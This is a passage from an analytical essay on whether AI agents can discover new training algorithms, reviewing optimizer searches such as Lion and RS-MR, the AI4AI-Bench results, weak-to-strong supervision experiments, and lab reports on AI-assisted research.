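Muon's loss was almost 11 per cent below AdamW's, which by the same conversion would mean that AdamW needed two to four times as much compute. Wen and colleagues found a gap of only about 1.1-fold at a similar size, which is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues kept the model, data and batch size the same for all the optimizers, but don't describe tuning each one separately. They also stopped training after less than a third of the text that Chinchilla scaling recommends, and early results tend to exaggerate differences. If their test understates AdamW's performance, it may also understate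 Muon's.

An agent in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) also improved Muon, by about 5 per cent, on a model with 124 million parameters. It rescaled the averaged gradient before Muon's operation, much as RS-MR does, and added weight decay. Two separate projects arrived at nearly the same idea, which is mild evidence that the idea is good, but also fits Lambert's warning that similar models tend to propose similar ideas. Searches by random mutation can converge too. The one in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) settled on sign-based updates, as Lion's did, though it tested them in runs of only 500 steps.

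AI systems also design architectures. In the usual automated search, people list possible layers and connections, and a program looks for the best combination. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) has a language model write the list, then uses a conventional search to test combinations. The resulting networks beat published ones, including expert designs, on 11 tasks. A better benchmark score doesn't show how much compute a new design saves, or whether the saving would grow with scale.

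The best-documented new optimizer in leading models is still a human design, Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it in the pre-training of the Chinese models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Lion has reached production in a different kind of model, one that predicts clicks on Google's search ads. Companies publish little about their training, so a leading language model could have been trained with an AI-found rule without outsiders knowing.

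### Can these discoveries compound?

| Discovery | Kind of gain |
|---|---|
| VeLO | Compute-efficiency on small tasks, but a loss on large models |
| AutoML-Zero | None beyond existing methods |
| Lion | Compute-efficiency on some image tasks, and lower memory use |
| DiscoPOP | Better answers from preference training, with no clear compute equivalent |
| The Atari rule | Compute-efficiency, and possibly capability-ceiling |
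| RS-MR | Compute-efficiency, probably a few per cent over Muon |

Chi and colleagues, who expect most compounding to come from algorithm design, cite Adam as an improvement that researchers developed once and that has been useful ever since. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over gradient descent seems to be the same at every scale they tested. Developers have benefited from Adam for more than a decade, but the benefit hasn't grown, so it is a level effect, like that of a faster kernel.

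Most AI-found rules with a measurable gain appear to be of this type, but with smaller gains. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a 1.1-fold gain equals about three weeks of that growth. A tenfold gain would take 24 such discoveries, even if their gains didn't overlap.

A discovery also has to help with the next search. Lion's search changed programs at random, so a language model trained with Lion would not have improved its choice of changes, although using Lion might have reduced the compute needed for test runs. When a language model runs the search, a better optimizer can help to train the model that runs the next one. The quality of that model matters, since weaker language models in the architecture project sometimes failed to draw up a usable list.

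The feedback from any one discovery is still small. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of compute adds 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. At that rate, if RS-MR's 4 to 8 per cent carried over to the largest models, the next model would score between a quarter and half a point higher. That is several times the benefit of AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini, but less than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

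An optimizer could do more by removing an obstacle to scale, such as the limit on useful batch size. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon and Soap stayed stable while AdamW got worse, so a developer using either one could spread a run over more chips and finish it sooner. Lion shares some of this advantage. In one image test with very large batches, it was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than AdamW, and its lead grew with the batch size.

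The Atari work is a more promising sign for compounding, because the search itself improved when it had more varied environments. If that continued, returns to research might fall more slowly than they do when people or agents refine one optimizer. So far, though, the rule trains game-playing agents, which don't search for learning rules.

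## Do today's AI agents change how models learn, or only how training runs?

The searches that found Lion and DiscoPOP were designed by people to change only the update rule and the loss, respectively. A modern coding agent can edit anything in a training program, from the loss function to the number of steps, so its edits show whether it redesigns a weak training method or only tunes it.

### Four hours with a training program

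Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench, published in August 2026, to record those choices. It contains ten research repositories (complete sets of working code), each with a different kind of training algorithm. One fine-tunes a small language model on programming problems, another trains an image generator to make more attractive pictures, and another makes a language model forget part of what it has learned. Two originally do no training. One of these averages 72 finished image classifiers into a single model, and the other deletes 70 per cent of a language model's weights.

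An agent gets four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip. It can change the code, run its own experiments and check its ideas on a quick test any number of times. The researchers then keep only the edited code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with a program the agent never had access to.

The ten tasks use ten different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each to a scale from 0 to 1. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. If the original result is b and the agent's code achieves a better result x, then

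score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (perfect result − b)

In one task, the original code produced a model that followed its instructions on 42.4 per cent of prompts, and an agent's version raised this to 62.2 per cent. That closes 19.8 of the 57.6 points between the original and 100 per cent, for a score of 0.41.

The researchers tested six systems, built on three versions of GPT-5.6, two Claude 5 models and the Chinese model Kimi K3. They varied the level of reasoning effort, which gave 29 configurations, and ran 290 attempts in total. The mean score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the repository worse or produced no usable model.

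The averages are low partly because the scale measures against a perfect result, which is often impossible. In the weight-deleting task, a perfect result would require predicting every token of a text with certainty, which the floor in the scaling laws rules out. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure how well a human expert would do in the same four hours. So an average of 0.250 doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5 missed most of the improvements that anyone could have found.

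Scores also varied widely between tasks. Five attempts got a perfect score on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but no attempt scored above 0.13 on any of three other tasks.

### Tuning or redesign?

The researchers had a separate language model read the agents' edits to identify what they had changed. It could classify 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only how training ran, such as its length, the learning rate, which saved copy of the model to keep, or how many weights to train. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through the loss, the update rule, the data or a new source of correct answers. The first group averaged 0.126 and the second 0.226.

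Chi and colleagues point out that this comparison was not randomized. The stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so part of the gap may reflect their general ability. Ability probably doesn't explain all of it, since the second group also did better within four of the five models compared. Without the Sokoban task, however, the gap shrinks by nearly half, to 0.128 against 0.182.

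Counting changes to data as changes to learning makes little difference to the totals. Only 21 submissions changed the data, so at least 101 changed something else about how the model learned. The 66 submissions that added a new source of correct answers are harder to classify. For example, training a model to copy the best moves in Sokoban changes both the data and the objective.

The two groups don't correspond to throughput gains and compute-efficiency gains. A better learning rate counts as tuning here but can be a compute-efficiency gain. Training for longer is neither, because it uses more compute.

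A higher score on the benchmark could come from more compute, better use of it, or both. The original Sokoban code stops after 46 minutes, with a model that solves 17 per cent of the test puzzles. An agent's version could train for up to 12 hours, almost 16 times as long, and agents were told to make good use of that time. About 96 per cent of the classified submissions changed how long the model trained or how often it was saved. Running each original algorithm for as long as the agent's version would help separate the two effects.

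No one tested the edits on larger models either. Each submission trained or modified the model that came with its task, and the largest language models among these had about 7 billion parameters.

### Repairing a pruned model

The weight-deleting task, known as pruning, produced one of the clearest changes to a learning method. The original program estimates how much each weight matters, deletes the least important 70 per cent and stops. It leaves a language model with a perplexity of 53.4.

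One agent replaced this with three stages. It first used a different rule to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the rest. It then trained the pruned model layer by layer to imitate the unpruned one. Finally, it trained the whole pruned model on the unpruned model's predictions for 666 steps, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Perplexity fell to just over 13.

An early attempt gave a perplexity of 572. The agent traced this to a step that overwrote the first layer's input, so the pruning code read values from layer 31 instead. Chi and colleagues consider tracing a symptom to a specific mechanism the main skill that most submissions lacked.

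The new program changes how the model learns, since the old one involved no learning. It also uses much more compute, but the old program stops after one pass, so more compute wouldn't have helped it. In that narrow sense, the edit passes the test for a capability-ceiling gain, although the pruned model can't do anything that the unpruned one couldn't.

The techniques were familiar. Researchers often use distillation to repair pruned models, and imitation, which the best Sokoban agents used in place of reinforcement learning, is much older than language models. Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents recover a competent standard method but don't design a better one. These edits could still be valuable to a developer whose code is below standard, but they would do less for a leading laboratory that already uses the standard method.

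In the model-averaging task, a speedup helped one agent search for a better method. The agent loaded the relevant weights of all 72 classifiers into the chip's memory, which cut the time to test a mixture from about 190 seconds to 0.38. This made it easy to compare several ways of choosing the mixture. The best two it tried were about 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a plain average on the agent's own tests, but one of them, adding models one at a time if they help, was already well known.

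### Does more reasoning help?

The researchers chose how much reasoning each agent did, so this comparison is closer to an experiment. The table below shows how the agents' edits and scores changed with the effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Submissions that changed learning | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.094 |
| Low | 39% | 0.151 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.160 |
| High | 49% | 0.195 |
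| Extra high | 65% | 0.163 |
| Maximum | 64% | 0.196 |

Chi and colleagues argue that more reasoning effort helps mostly by making agents willing to change the learning method. A rough calculation suggests that this explains about half of the gain. If submissions that changed the method always scored 0.100 more than the others, raising their share from 8 to 64 per cent would add 0.056 to the mean score, which rose by 0.102. Agents that reasoned more also ran more tests and were less likely to submit something unusable. Among the GPT systems, the median number of tests rose from 4 at the lowest effort setting to 16 at the highest, and the median cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60.

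One task can greatly affect the overall score. Claude Opus 5's overall score fell from 0.278 to 0.190 at the extra-high setting, almost entirely because its Sokoban score fell from 1.000 to 0.144. Each configuration attempted each task only once, so luck may explain some of these differences.

### What other tests reward

An agent that is free to edit the learning algorithm won't necessarily do so. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project gives an agent one file that trains a small language model and lets it change anything in the file, including the architecture and optimizer. The agent tests each change in a five-minute training run. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison by Fabio Ferreira and colleagues in which the agents' edits worked largely like hyperparameter search. The agents also did worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two conventional programs that search for good settings without reading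 any code.

That is strong evidence against treating every code edit as a new algorithm. It is weaker evidence about what agents could discover with longer runs, because a five-minute run can reveal the benefit of a better learning rate but not of an update rule that helps only late in training.

PostTrainBench sets a broader task, in which an agent tries to turn a base model, which has only had pre-training, into a useful assistant. The benchmark compares the result with the assistant the model's developer released. According to Chi and colleagues, the choice of data and starting model matters more on this benchmark than the objective. An agent could therefore do very well, and even achieve a compute-efficiency gain, without changing the learning algorithm.

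Some agents described as self-improving don't train a model. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that let agents rewrite their own notes, prompts or tools after playing a game, while the underlying model stayed fixed. Across six games, performance improved on new examples of the same difficulty in 16 of the 18 combinations of method and game, and on harder examples in 14. When the agents moved to another game that needed similar skills, performance improved in only 9. The rewrites help a fixed model use its abilities better, but much of what the agents wrote down was specific to the game they had practised.

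### Where agents beat researchers

Agents did much better on a research problem with a clear measure of success. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The answer could matter if future models become too capable for people to check their work. In the test, the aim is for the strong model to learn a task from the weak one without copying its mistakes.

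The lowest expected score is what the weak model achieves alone, and the highest is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. A method's result is the share of this gap that it recovers:

share recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap between the two reference scores in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the reference scores were 60 and 80, for example, the humans' result would be 64.6 and the agents' 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

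If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours, and the agents could also work in parallel. That advantage matters to a company deciding how to do research, but it makes the result a poor measure of how good each idea was. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

This is still better evidence of a change in learning than anything in AI4AI-Bench. The agents were looking for a way to learn more from flawed supervision, and running the same training faster would have reproduced the same mistakes. It might even be a capability-ceiling gain, because more training on wrong answers may never close the gap. Confirming that would require testing whether the older methods level off as compute grows.

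People had already turned the problem into a number for the agents to improve, which may be why the agents did so well. It also means the result provides little evidence about whether agents can recognise an important weakness in today's learning algorithms before anyone has defined a test for it.

### What the agents do inside OpenAI

Leading laboratories have far more compute than these benchmarks allow, and they can test agents' ideas on models that outsiders never see. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

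By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute by then, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

The company sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the shares for technical help and monitoring training runs had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

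Most of this evidence concerns how research is carried out. An agent that fixes an experiment saves a researcher's time, and the experiment might then lead to a better learning rule, but the figures don't show how often that happened. They are most relevant to how much AI capability raises research effort, the least certain factor in the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at where agents succeed and fail. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of multi-hour research jobs without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference.

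The low success rate on inference code, one of the main places to look for throughput gains, is surprising given the large speedups that agents achieve in kernel benchmarks. A likely reason is that a benchmark kernel is a small program with a clear test, while a company's inference system has many connected parts. Checking a training run can save a lot of compute if it catches a failure early, but it doesn't change the learning algorithm.

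None of these success rates measures whether agents discovered better learning methods. OpenAI also tracks lines of code, the number of experiments and an index of model capability. A rise in the index could come from better algorithms or from more compute. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to publish what the agents changed and test the new training recipe against the old one with equal compute.

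### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for one of its leading models, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. It does find that AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which reports the interview, explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve successor systems. This is the loose definition, which requires only some feedback.

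The two accounts may therefore be compatible. According to figures the newspaper cites from the October report, AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated human guidance. AI could help developers a lot with coding but speed up the whole research process much less, because experiments and decisions still take time.

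Kavukcuoglu's statement is weaker evidence about the kind of improvement. The News International doesn't mention any specific discovery that he credits for Gemini's progress, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. AlphaEvolve's throughput gain, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, is much better documented.

### Inspiration and perspiration

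Anthropic argues that agents could speed up AI progress without inventing new learning algorithms. Ideas such as the transformer and mixture of experts arrive years apart. In the years between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work, so automating it could make progress much faster even if people kept choosing the research directions.

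That work can be worth a lot of money even when the training algorithm stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

The argument is convincing for a large speedup, but less so for a self-sustaining one. Suppose that choosing directions takes 5 per cent of researchers' time and Claude does everything else instantly. By Amdahl's law, each researcher becomes 20 times as productive, but no more than that. Anthropic expects the gains to compound because its models improve too. For that to happen, either AI must take over a growing share of the remaining work or the discoveries themselves must keep raising the growth rate.

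Big ideas have also contributed more to past progress than the argument suggests. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for far more of the efficiency gain than all the small refinements together. The evidence on data is more favourable to Anthropic, because collecting, filtering and testing text is repetitive work that agents can do. This work may explain more of the recent progress than new architectures do.

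Whether AI can choose research directions is harder to test. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when a human researcher was about to take a detour, and Claude Mythos Preview picked a better next step than the researcher in 64 per cent of them. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgement than the people it works with.

Anthropic thinks research judgement may improve with scale, as other abilities have. It also considers that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that progress might then need a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. A person or an AI would still have to think of that idea, though automating routine work would let a laboratory test it sooner.
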